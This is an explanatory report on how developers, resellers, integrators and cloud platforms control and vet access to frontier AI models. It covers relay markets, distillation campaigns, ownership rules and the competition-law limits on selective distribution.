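# How resellers, integrators and cloud platforms are vetted for access to frontier AI models

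## Who stands between a frontier model and its users, and who decides which of them get access?

Many customers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, get access through another firm and never deal with the developer. Someone has to decide which firms may provide this access. CloudKeeper, a company that helps businesses control their cloud spending, became an authorised reseller of Claude, the model family of the American developer Anthropic, in February 2026. Its customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) platform for models from many developers. CloudKeeper also took part in AWS's own reseller programme, but it still had to apply to Anthropic directly and win its authorisation, as it recounted in *Expanding Seamless and Secure Access to Claude AI Models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

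Most model developers on Amazon Bedrock did not require resellers to get their separate approval. AWS opened the service to its resellers in October 2025, and Chen's *Amazon Bedrock Now Available for Partner Resale* listed eleven suppliers whose models they could sell, with a footnote that "certain limitations" applied to Anthropic's. The reseller Opti9 reports that it could sell models from Meta, Mistral and others immediately, while Anthropic put it through a separate approval process. RapidScale (2026) described an application that took months and a "highly selective initial cohort". Resellers have an incentive to make their admission sound exclusive, but the accounts agree that a firm AWS had already accepted could not sell Claude until Anthropic accepted it too.

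An intermediary is any firm between the developer and the end user. A reseller sells access to the developer's model, largely unchanged, to its own customers. An integrator builds the model into its own product or a client's systems. A cloud platform offers the model to its account holders from its own computing infrastructure. Each has its own customers, called onward customers, whom the developer may never see.

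### One request, four routes

A defender and an attacker could send a model the same request to find security flaws in a piece of code, so preventing misuse depends largely on who can see the request and who knows the person who sent it.

With a direct account, the analyst's employer accepts the developer's terms and uses its own access key to send the request to the developer's servers. Anthropic publishes the documents that bind such a customer, including a usage policy and a list of the countries it serves. Anthropic holds the contract, receives the prompt and can close the account. It may also require proof of identity for certain capabilities. An outside firm, Persona Identities, checks that proof, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The developer may still know much more about the employer than about the analyst, because a whole department can share one key.

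Buying through a reseller changes whom the customer orders from and pays, but may change little else. Carahsoft, for example, sells Claude to US public bodies. Under the version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for those buyers, an agency orders from and pays Carahsoft, but its terms of use are with Anthropic, which still provides the service and can ask the agency for information to verify its identity and use. Anthropic may suspend or end access if the agency or any of its users breaks the terms. It may also do so if Carahsoft fails to pay Anthropic, so an agency can lose access even if it has done nothing wrong. The agency may not resell the service without Anthropic's express approval.

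The chain of resellers grows longer on a cloud platform. According to a 2024 AWS guide for customers who buy through distributors, the customer keeps its own AWS account and its contract with AWS, but joins that account to one belonging to the distributor. The bill comes from the distributor or from a smaller seller that the distributor supplies. In billing-only mode, the distributor sees the customer's usage and invoices. With all features switched on, it also controls what the customer's accounts can do and may gain access to their content, and the customer cannot switch back. Some distributors instead give buyers access through the distributor's own AWS account, so AWS deals with the distributor as the account holder.

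Anthropic's approval of a distributor can extend to the resellers that distributor supplies. Westcon-Comstor's *Bringing Anthropic’s Claude to the channel through AWS* announced a reseller agreement with Anthropic and told the resellers Westcon-Comstor supplies that they could now offer Claude. By choosing its resellers, Westcon-Comstor does part of the vetting that Anthropic did itself for CloudKeeper.

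When access comes through an integrator, the analyst may not know which model answers. The analyst types a request into a code-review product, for example, and the product's server adds its own instructions and sends everything to the model's developer under the integrator's key. The developer receives the text without knowing who wrote it. The integrator has a contract with the developer, but the analyst's employer has a contract only with the integrator.

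OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, tries to narrow that gap by asking integrators to attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, made by scrambling an email address or account number so that OpenAI cannot read it. If OpenAI's monitoring finds a clear violation, it can block that one code. Without codes, OpenAI acts against the whole product. It returns errors and sends a warning email after repeated high-risk requests, and if they continue past a deadline of usually seven days, it cuts off the integrator's access to the model. So far these blocks concern biology and chemistry. But the identifier is optional, and OpenAI has to rely on the integrator to stop a blocked user from opening a new account under a new code.

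A cloud platform can keep a developer from seeing how customers use its model. The analyst's employer signs with AWS, picks Claude from Bedrock's catalogue and sends the request to AWS's machines. AWS's *Data protection* explains that when a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software into accounts that its own Bedrock team owns and runs. Developers have no access to those accounts, so they see neither the logs nor the prompts. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic staff cannot reach the infrastructure.

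AWS therefore does the monitoring. Its staff do not review prompts or answers for most models, but Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. For these models, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and carries out the review itself, according to its *Data retention* documentation. Some customers can obtain an exemption. If AWS suspects abuse, it may question the customer and suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock, as described in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

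This arrangement is recent. When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS pass their prompts to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported the objection of Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, that Bedrock's value lay in being a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers. By November AWS had stopped sharing the content. This addressed the customers' complaint but made suspicious activity harder to detect, because AWS and Anthropic each see only part of a project that someone splits between Bedrock and a direct Anthropic account.

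The identifiers that integrators attach to requests do not solve this problem. Vercel's gateway forwards requests from other firms' applications to many developers' models. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the identifier goes to whichever provider serves the request. When Bedrock serves Claude, that provider is AWS, so the identifier presumably does not help Anthropic.

The company that bills a customer for a model is not always the one that processes the prompts. Microsoft sells Claude through its Foundry service and bills for it through Azure, its cloud. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* documentation, however, Anthropic operates the Claude service, processes the prompts and reviews flagged content, even where the model runs on Azure's machines. Microsoft itself processes the prompts for many other models in its catalogue. AWS customers can use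 Claude through Bedrock, which AWS runs, or through a version that Anthropic runs with AWS login and billing, described in Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*.

| Route | Contract with the customer | Sees the prompts | Knows the customer | Can cut access off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Reseller of the developer's own service | Reseller for payment, developer for terms of use | Developer | Reseller, and developer on request | Developer |
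| Integrator's product | Integrator | Integrator and developer | Integrator | Integrator, or developer for one user code or the whole product |
| Cloud platform that runs the model | Cloud platform | Cloud platform | Cloud platform | Cloud platform |

### Why one checklist will not do

A reseller controls who buys access to a model but seldom needs to see their prompts. A developer therefore needs to know how the reseller establishes who its customers are, who owns them and where they operate, and whether it will refuse a lucrative order. How well the reseller filters dangerous requests is mostly irrelevant. BizCloud Experts, which resells Claude on Bedrock, may offer it only in regions that Anthropic approves, and says that it keeps its customers within Anthropic's terms. Both commitments depend on how well it knows its buyers.

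An integrator controls what the model is used for. A support assistant that answers only questions about parcel deliveries offers little to a person planning a cyberattack, even if nobody checks who that person is. OpenAI similarly says in *Safety best practices* that narrowing the inputs and outputs an application allows reduces the potential for misuse. Vetting therefore has to cover the product. If a product passes on whatever its users type and returns whatever the model answers, its owner is close to being a reseller and needs a reseller's checks as well.

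Anthropic draws this line customer by customer. An intermediary can register its customers with Anthropic, and Anthropic's *List User Profiles* shows that each entry can carry one of two labels. The default, "application", is for someone using a product built on Claude, and "passthrough" is for a company to which the intermediary resells access. Labeling each customer separately is sensible because one firm often serves both kinds. BizCloud Experts, for example, resells Claude and also builds it into clients' systems.

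When a cloud platform hosts a model on infrastructure it controls, the developer has handed over a working copy and cannot watch what happens to it. Vetting therefore focuses on the platform's security and on whether it will monitor customers as strictly as the developer would. The platform is also often a competitor. AWS sells its own Nova and Titan models alongside Claude and models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Large resellers carry competing models too. SoftwareOne, which operates in over 70 countries, presents its Claude authorisation as part of a "multivendor" offer (SoftwareOne, 2026). A condition that a developer defends as a security measure may therefore burden a competitor or steer a distributor away from competing products, and competition authorities will want to know whether its purpose is to protect security or to limit competition.

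### Who sets the criteria

Developers set conditions for access to their own models, as Anthropic does for resellers on Bedrock. They can also stop organisations from passing access on to their customers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is for approved security professionals, and an organisation that has this access in a managed workspace cannot extend it to its customers or any third party.

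Cloud platforms set criteria for the resellers in their programmes and decide which services those resellers may sell. They also set criteria for account holders. Every Bedrock customer can use Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Mythos 5.1, which belongs to a line that Anthropic releases only to a limited group, requires verification.

A government can override both. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said it had to disable the two models for everyone to comply. On Bedrock it had to ask AWS to revoke access. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, firms that had built Fable 5 into their products faced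 interruptions even where their own staff were American. Anthropic restored access by 1 July, after the department lifted the controls, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026). Whoever sets an access criterion, someone along the route must have the information it depends on, and on most of the routes above nobody has a record of each end user's nationality.

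### Knowing the customer and choosing the distributor

Know-your-customer checks collect such facts by verifying who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for. Banks have long run them to catch money laundering. Checkers look for the beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately owns or controls a company, directly or through others, because a company that looks acceptable can buy on behalf of one that the developer would refuse. AI companies use the term for checks that vary widely in depth. Under that heading, OpenAI advises integrators to make users register and log in, perhaps through a Gmail or LinkedIn account, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. None of these steps reveals a customer's owner or purpose. Anthropic's register of onward customers has fields for country and type of entity, but the intermediary fills them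 in and Anthropic does not verify them. For stronger verification, the intermediary can use Anthropic's *User Profiles* system to send a customer a link to Anthropic's own Verification Portal.

In selective distribution, a supplier sells only to distributors that it chooses on specified criteria and that agree not to sell to unauthorised distributors. Makers of perfume, watches and electronics have worked this way in Europe for decades. EU law distinguishes qualitative criteria, which assess the applicant's fitness, such as its training or security, without capping numbers, from quantitative criteria, which directly limit how many distributors the supplier admits. Suppliers need more justification for quantitative criteria, under tests that the EU courts have developed since the 1970s. Anthropic approves resellers individually and forbids unapproved resale, so its programme looks much like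 selective distribution. It is harder to tell whether its criteria are purely qualitative, but RapidScale's mention of a small first cohort suggests that they were not, at least during the pilot.

Competition law limits how developers choose their resellers. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between independent firms that restrict competition, unless their benefits qualify them for an exemption. It applies both to a contract between a developer and a reseller and to a pact between two developers about whom to admit. Many ordinary distribution contracts avoid individual scrutiny through a block exemption, an EU regulation that presumes classes of agreements lawful if they meet its conditions, which usually include a market-share ceiling. Article 102 prohibits a firm from abusing a dominant position, even without an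 agreement. A firm is dominant if it has enough market power to act largely independently of rivals and customers, and its refusal to supply someone can be an abuse. A reseller that Anthropic turned away could therefore argue under Article 101 that Anthropic's agreements with the admitted resellers unlawfully shut it out, but under Article 102 it would first have to show that Anthropic is dominant. The rough American counterparts are Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2, which prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to. Section 2 can apply to a firm on its way to a monopoly, which Article 102 cannot, but Article 102 also covers unfair terms that a dominant firm imposes on its customers. American law also has no separate doctrine of selective distribution. Courts judge such systems under Section 1 by their effects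 on competition, as they do other restraints between a supplier and its distributors.

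## What has gone wrong through unvetted or badly vetted intermediaries?

A developer that turns resellers away may have to convince a court or competition authority that its criteria prevent real harm. Most of the evidence comes from sales of American models to buyers in China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models. Some sellers never asked a developer for permission. Others got access through accounts that authorised cloud platforms had opened without finding out who was behind them. Some Chinese-owned companies were able to buy access in Singapore because OpenAI's and Google's rules did not exclude them.

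### Sellers that never asked for permission

A relay service is an unauthorised seller that passes customers' requests to a model through accounts held in other names. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026), an investigation for the legal publication Lawfare, described an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants make their living from this trade. Such sellers advertise openly on the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram, and they take payment in yuan. The building detail comes from The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which cites one occupant as saying that six of roughly 30 tenants were in the business. The story shows that the sellers make little effort to hide, but not how many there are.

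Team Cymru, a company that tracks malicious activity on the internet, tried to measure the market by counting its relay servers. A relay server collects requests from many customers and forwards them under its own accounts, so the developer sees one account holder where there may be dozens of people. Press reports of the study in September 2026 put the count at 10,000, 10,800 or 80,000 servers. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays during eight days of scanning and that its total later passed 80,000. *Team Cymru unmasks shady Chinese proxy network* (Cimpanu, 2026) used the early count, rounded down.

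Both figures count servers, and one seller can run many of them, so neither measures the number of sellers or customers. The increase to 80,000 may be due as much to further scanning as to new relays, so it doesn't prove that the market grew sevenfold.

Team Cymru also examined the traffic of 304 relays that sellers had set up on rented servers in the United States. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them. Over eight days in late August, those addresses sent about 14 terabytes of data and received more than seven. They sent an average of up to 3.5 gigabytes each, far more than anyone types, so software must have produced most of it. A developer that blocks users by location would have seen only the American servers. Hosting companies could not easily have ended the trade either, because the 10,867 relays were spread across 457 networks and no provider hosted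 more than about 11% of them.

Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes of traffic directly to Anthropic and received 1.4 gigabytes in return. Team Cymru said this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. It could not read the prompts or answers, so it could not tell whether anyone was distilling the model (training another model on its outputs). The high ratio of data sent to data received is weak evidence of distillation, because programming tools often send long files with each request and get back a few changed lines, whereas someone distilling a model wants its answers.

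The buyers include both Chinese AI laboratories and ordinary developers. ChinaTalk's *How to buy cheap Claude tokens* (May 2026) objected that Anthropic had described relay services as if a few Chinese AI laboratories had designed them for their own purposes. It argued that a much larger trade sells ordinary Chinese developers access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price.

Those developers may not get the model they pay for. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relay platforms swap a cheaper model for the advertised one and that some resell users' data to other developers for training, according to Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks*. The ministry has its own reasons to discourage Chinese users from sending data abroad, but Okta, an American company that sells login and identity software, warned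 of the same substitution in *Free tokens for sale* (August 2026). A count of relays therefore overstates how much frontier access their customers get.

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which track the value of an ordinary currency. Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspected of links to China rose above their normal level in the days after American developers released new models. This may reflect a rush to try each new model, but the company, which sells tools for tracing such payments, acknowledged that its data could not confirm the cause.

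Sources disagree about whose rule these sales break. Chainalysis attributes the ban on Chinese users to the US government, and Feldman calls the sales illegal but also attributes the ban to the model developers. Anthropic describes its refusal to sell in China as its own decision, made for national security reasons. If only a developer's terms forbid a sale, the developer's main remedy is to close the account, and relay services plan for closures.

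### Distillation campaigns that ran through resellers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed account of how AI laboratories have used such sellers. In it, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies concentrated on the abilities it considers most distinctive in Claude, which are reasoning through long tasks, using software tools and writing code.

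The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. A reviewer checking the accounts one at a time would have found little to object to. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic said the laboratories bought access from commercial relay services, which spread the requests across Anthropic's own service and third-party cloud platforms. One relay network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that such mixed traffic can hide malicious activity.

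A relay operator can also keep the questions and answers that pass through its machines. Okta, drawing on ChinaTalk's research, described selling prompts as an important second source of income for these services. A laboratory could then buy Claude's answers to other people's questions without sending a request itself, so no check on who uses an account would detect the laboratory.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in attributing the campaigns to each of the three companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It based this on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, what other firms saw on their own platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company move nearly half its traffic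 to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic's account is specific, but outsiders cannot test it because the company described the evidence without releasing the records. In the same statement, Anthropic argues for export controls and claims that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The number of exchanges does not prove that claim, because it does not measure how much the laboratories' own models gained.

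In July 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property, after speculation that Moonshot had used American technology to train its model Kimi K3, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. In September three US security agencies warned of large-scale distillation campaigns by Chinese AI firms, Markovic reported.

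### Authorised channels with weak checks

After the campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes it said fraudsters exploited most often. Cloud platforms have a similar weakness because they give new customers free credit to spend on AI models.

Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising cheap access to AI models on underground forums and messaging platforms, and believed these were only a fraction of the total. One of them, Poison Claude, charged 5–15% of Anthropic's official per-token price. It advertised that it could do this by pooling accounts that had each received $100 of promotional credit from AWS to spend on Bedrock. Okta thought the accounts had probably been opened fraudulently.

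The operators had accidentally left a status page public, and it listed 881 users, 872 of them active. These figures come from the service's own counters. Since almost every user was "active", the word may mean only that nobody had closed the account. Even so, the figures indicate the size of one seller, which Team Cymru's count of servers does not.

Another service, Ecomagent, attributed its low prices to the free credit that technology companies give startups. This credit is attractive because the sums can be large. Google gives AI startups up to $350,000, and Anthropic gives between $25,000 and $100,000. A sample answer on Ecomagent's website carried a label typical of Google's cloud platform, but the label did not appear when Okta tested the service, so its link to Google is less certain than Poison Claude's link to AWS. Ecomagent's status page listed nearly 970 users, according to The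 Hacker News.

Okta told Anthropic, AWS and Google what it had found. If its reading of Poison Claude is right, whoever opened the accounts became a direct customer of AWS, so Anthropic's approval of resellers had no bearing on the case. Only AWS would have been able to ask who they were or notice the pooling in its logs.

A firm can also pass an honest check and misuse its access later. Lenhard (2026), in *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, described brokers who buy unused AI credit from startups and resell it. One message that founders forwarded to Lenhard offered access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at 40–50% below the list price. A broker claimed to have an account that could spend $100,000 a day. This evidence is only a few messages and a sales claim, so it doesn't show how large the trade is. But a startup that sells its credit was probably a real startup when it applied, and a better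 application form would not have stopped it.

Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reported that criminals hijack other people's AI accounts and resell the access. These accounts are in the names of genuine customers, who may discover the theft only when the bill arrives.

Prices offer a clue to which of these sources matters most. A relay can't stay in business by paying the list price and reselling at a tenth of it, so one that charges so little must be using free credit, stolen accounts or flat-fee subscriptions shared among many people, or selling a different model from the one it advertises. This suggests that developers and cloud platforms could do most by tightening promotions and sign-up checks.

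### Customers that nobody's rules excluded

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both American companies confirmed it. The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies it accuses of ties to China's military. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* (2026) and the Italian financial newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore stressed in covering the investigation that the sales were legal.

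The Atlantic Council pointed out that the list limits what the US Defense Department itself may buy. Export law did not stop the subsidiaries of listed companies from buying access to AI models. The sellers deceived no one, and the buyers met the sellers' criteria without misrepresenting who they were.

The developers had chosen different criteria for access. OpenAI blocks access from mainland China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its safeguards. It told the Financial Times that it did not think nationality alone should decide access. Google sells in both Hong Kong and Singapore and relies on usage policies that forbid distillation. It conceded that a border does little to stop a determined user. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies and the foreign firms they own, wherever those firms are based.

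In June, OpenAI suspended access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, and it reported them to the US government. It disclosed this only after the newspaper contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. The suspension shows why someone might agree with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, who argues that Chinese firms should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever they log in from. But it also suggests that OpenAI's monitoring worked, because the company could tell that the users were connected to Alibaba.

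Anthropic's stricter rule did not keep Alibaba out either, if Anthropic is right. The Next Web reported that Anthropic told Congress it believed Alibaba had created around 25,000 fake accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million interactions with Claude, which would be more than the three February campaigns combined. Refusing a company that would have bought access openly may therefore lead it to use fake accounts, which the developer has to find before it can monitor them. The comparison with OpenAI is rough, because Anthropic may look harder for fake accounts, and a company that means to distil a model may prefer them even when it could buy access openly.

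### How much better vetting could reach

None of these investigations blames an authorised reseller such as CloudKeeper or Westcon-Comstor. On this evidence, stricter admission checks for resellers would not have prevented any of the cases. Resellers may still be a source of unnoticed leaks, because Team Cymru saw servers and data volumes, Okta saw advertisements and status pages, and neither could see the contract behind an account. When a distributor lets buyers use its own AWS account, even AWS may not know who those buyers are.

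Vetting authorised intermediaries could achieve the most with cloud platforms. Before letting a platform offer its model, a developer can ask how the platform checks new accounts and whether promotional credit can pay for the most capable models. It can also ask the platform to share signs of coordinated use. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing its own technical indicators with cloud providers, other AI laboratories and the authorities. These measures could have exposed the accounts behind Poison Claude and any of the distillation traffic that went through cloud platforms, though nobody has published how much did.

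If platforms were stricter, some relay operators would also go back to signing up directly with developers. The 17 relays that Team Cymru watched were already sending requests directly to Anthropic rather than through an authorised intermediary. Anthropic described relay networks as having no single point of failure, since a new account replaces each one it bans. A developer that vets its partners carefully will mostly move the problem to its own accounts if it requires only an email address and a payment card to open one.

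The Singapore sales would have been the easiest to prevent, because the subsidiaries bought in their own names. An ownership rule would have stopped them if every developer had applied it and passed it on to every platform and reseller. Whether the rule would also have kept the models from the parent companies depends on how well developers, platforms and resellers can detect buyers using false names.

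## Which criteria do developers apply today?

Anthropic refuses any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region it does not serve (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). It introduced this rule in September 2025, before the Singapore sales became public, because Chinese groups were already buying through subsidiaries abroad.

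Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if its managers abroad object. Anthropic also said that such companies could use Claude to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries. A competition authority would treat these two reasons very differently, because protecting American firms from a rival is not in itself a security purpose.

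Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had spent 15 years at international firms in China, called Anthropic's ban on China-controlled companies the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*. Cook expected a modest immediate effect. An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which would mean the banned companies had been spending a good deal.

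### How the ownership rule works

Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy lists the countries it serves and sets rules for which customers count as coming from elsewhere. Anthropic updated the policy with effect from 12 November 2026 and called the change a clarification. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the policy excludes organisations that are incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that are controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. The 2025 announcement had mentioned only companies as majority owners, so the wording now explicitly covers cases such as a firm registered in the Cayman Islands whose founder lives in Shanghai and holds most of the shares.

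The policy also applies to Claude bought through cloud platforms and resellers, and the nationality of a company's staff is irrelevant, as Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* explained. A reseller in Warsaw therefore cannot supply Claude to the Polish subsidiary of a Russian group, even if all the subsidiary's staff are Polish.

A 50% threshold can give two answers when ownership runs through several companies. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a Dutch software firm. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shenzhen company 36% of the Dutch firm, which is below the threshold. Treating a majority stake as full ownership at each step gives it 60%, which is above the threshold. Anthropic's announcement did not specify which method to use. The separate test of control would probably exclude the Dutch firm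 anyway, but outsiders can identify shareholdings much more easily than control. For example, a founder with 30% of the shares may appoint the whole board under a private agreement.

OpenAI's published rule concerns location. The company may block or suspend an account for accessing its services, or offering access to them, outside the countries listed in *Supported countries and territories*. The part about offering access binds resellers, since a reseller may have its office in a supported country and a buyer outside one. The list includes Afghanistan but not China, so it does not simply follow American alliances.

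Anthropic describes itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. Some Chinese companies have still got around the rule. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarised a Financial Times investigation from July 2026, which found that the payments company Ant gave staff corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Some companies used foreign subsidiaries to get access through cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure. These workarounds reportedly broke Anthropic's rule but not American or Chinese law.

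### What a Claude partner has to sign

Anthropic launched the Claude Partner Network in March 2026 for consultancies and other firms that help businesses use Claude. Members get training, technical support, marketing money and the right to display Anthropic's trademarks. The *Claude Partner Network Agreement* expressly gives them no right to use, resell or sublicense Anthropic's services, so a partner needs a customer agreement to use Claude and a separate authorisation to sell it.

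To join, a firm applies through an online portal, accepts the agreement and waits for written approval, which Anthropic grants in its "sole discretion". Under the agreement, Anthropic need not admit a firm that meets every listed condition or give a reason for refusal. However, a firm must meet several of the agreement's conditions to sign it truthfully.

The first concerns sanctions. The applicant warrants that neither it nor anyone acting for it is based in a territory under comprehensive sanctions or is a "restricted party", meaning a person or firm with whom Americans may not freely do business under four sets of rules: the US Treasury's sanctions, the US Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions, the EU's consolidated sanctions list and the UK Treasury's list. The Pentagon's 1260H list, which includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, is not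 one of the four, but partners must also follow the Supported Regions Policy, which excludes all three companies.

Government ownership has a separate test and threshold. An applicant must disclose in writing any stake, however small, that a government body holds in it or its affiliates. Under the agreement, government bodies include any company or fund in which a state, a political party or a member of a ruling family holds at least 30%. An applicant must therefore disclose a sovereign wealth fund's 5% stake. It need not disclose a bank's stake on this ground if a state owns 20% of the bank without controlling it.

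A disclosed government stake does not disqualify an applicant under the agreement. The disclosure requirement seems intended to prevent bribery rather than to protect national security, since the agreement treats employees of state-owned companies as government officials and bars partners from offering officials anything of value in return for favours. A firm must also disclose any official, or close relative of an official, who has a financial interest in it or works on the partnership. Neither disclosure shows whether a foreign state could obtain the model through the firm.

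The warranty on past conduct is stricter. The applicant must confirm, after proper inquiry and to the best of its knowledge, that it has no conviction for bribery, corruption, fraud or money laundering and is not under investigation for any of them. Convictions count however old they are, and an open investigation counts whatever its eventual outcome. A large consultancy could find this difficult to sign. The wording doesn't make clear whether disclosing a conviction or investigation is enough to satisfy the requirement, as it is for government stakes. Partners must also answer Anthropic's due-diligence questions, renew their certifications when asked, and report any new investigation immediately.

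The agreement sets few security requirements. A partner must take "reasonable care" of Anthropic's confidential information and report a confirmed breach affecting it within 72 hours. The partner does not have to hold a security certificate or meet a particular technical standard. These terms are defensible for a programme that does not itself provide access to a model, but they are a poor template for agreements with resellers or platforms, whose failures could expose the service itself.

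Anthropic may inspect a partner's books and records during the agreement and for a year afterwards. It must give reasonable notice and pay for the inspection, and the partner has ten business days to cooperate. Such an audit could show whether a partner paid a bribe or misspent marketing money, but it would be much less useful for finding out what the partner's customers did with Claude.

A partner must report a change of control to Anthropic within 30 days. The definition covers a buyer acquiring more than half of the votes or shares, a merger that leaves the existing shareholders with less than half, and a sale of substantially all the firm's assets. Anthropic may end the agreement immediately, but only within 30 days of receiving the notice. A new owner can therefore be in the programme for a month before Anthropic learns of the change. The clause does not cover an investor who buys 45%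 and takes over the board, though the partner would have to report that deal if it made one of the partner's earlier warranties untrue.

Anthropic's partner agreement is expressly non-exclusive, so partners may work with its competitors. This removes one of the more obvious objections under competition law. But a partner's position is weak in other respects. Either side can terminate on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, and Anthropic can change the terms by posting a new version. If a change is materially adverse to a partner, the partner's only remedy is to terminate.

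### Published tiers and private admission

After admitting a firm, Anthropic ranks it by public numerical criteria. Anthropic's *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) sets out three tiers. "Select" requires ten people with a current Anthropic certification, two customers using Claude in production and one published customer story. "Preferred" requires 100 certified people, 15 such customers and three stories. "Global Premier" requires 1,000 certified people, 100 such customers across at least three regions, 15 stories and a joint business plan. Anthropic checks the figures every quarter and promotes firms on fixed dates. With narrow exceptions, it demotes a firm only at the annual review, after 90 days' notice and a chance to make up the shortfall.

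These numerical criteria do not cap how many firms can reach a tier, so they are not quantitative in the competition-law sense. Anthropic stresses that they are the same for a ten-person firm and a global consultancy. However, a ten-person firm would need a hundred times as many staff to reach the top tier, so that tier still favours large firms.

The agreement also lets Anthropic choose a partner's tier at its sole discretion, which is in tension with publishing a ladder of tiers. A partner denied a promotion could point out that the programme guide prevails over the general agreement where the two conflict. That argument would help only if the guide contains the tier requirements, and Anthropic may change the guide at any time.

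Admission has no comparable tiers. New members start at a level called Registered and commit to having at least ten certified people. More than 40,000 firms had applied by June 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Updates Partner Program As Enterprise AI Adoption Grows* (2026) quotes Karl Kadon, Anthropic's head of partner experience, as saying that the program was not something "where just anybody can call themselves a partner". Millward's *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Claude Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion* (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 partner companies had certified staff by the end of August. These figures don't give an admission rate, because some members may not yet have certified anyone and some applications may still have been waiting. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many firms it refused, or why.

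### Resellers and the terms that travel with the model

The reseller contract, which matters most for access, is harder to find. Anthropic's *Referral Partner Program Terms and Conditions* (2025) are public and cover firms that introduce customers to Anthropic for a fee. Anthropic's terms page has entries for consumers, commercial customers, schools, prepaid credit and trademarks, but none for resellers. Firms can read the terms for recommending Claude or advising on it before they sign, but apparently not the terms for selling it.

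Resellers' announcements do not supply the missing criteria. Automat-it (2026), a cloud consultancy for startups and one of the resellers Anthropic authorised in the first round, mentioned its top-level standing with AWS and its experience with cloud governance and cost control, but did not say whether Anthropic had required either. Reseller contracts probably have sanctions and bribery requirements at least as demanding as the Partner Network's, since resellers handle both customers and their payments, but this is an inference.

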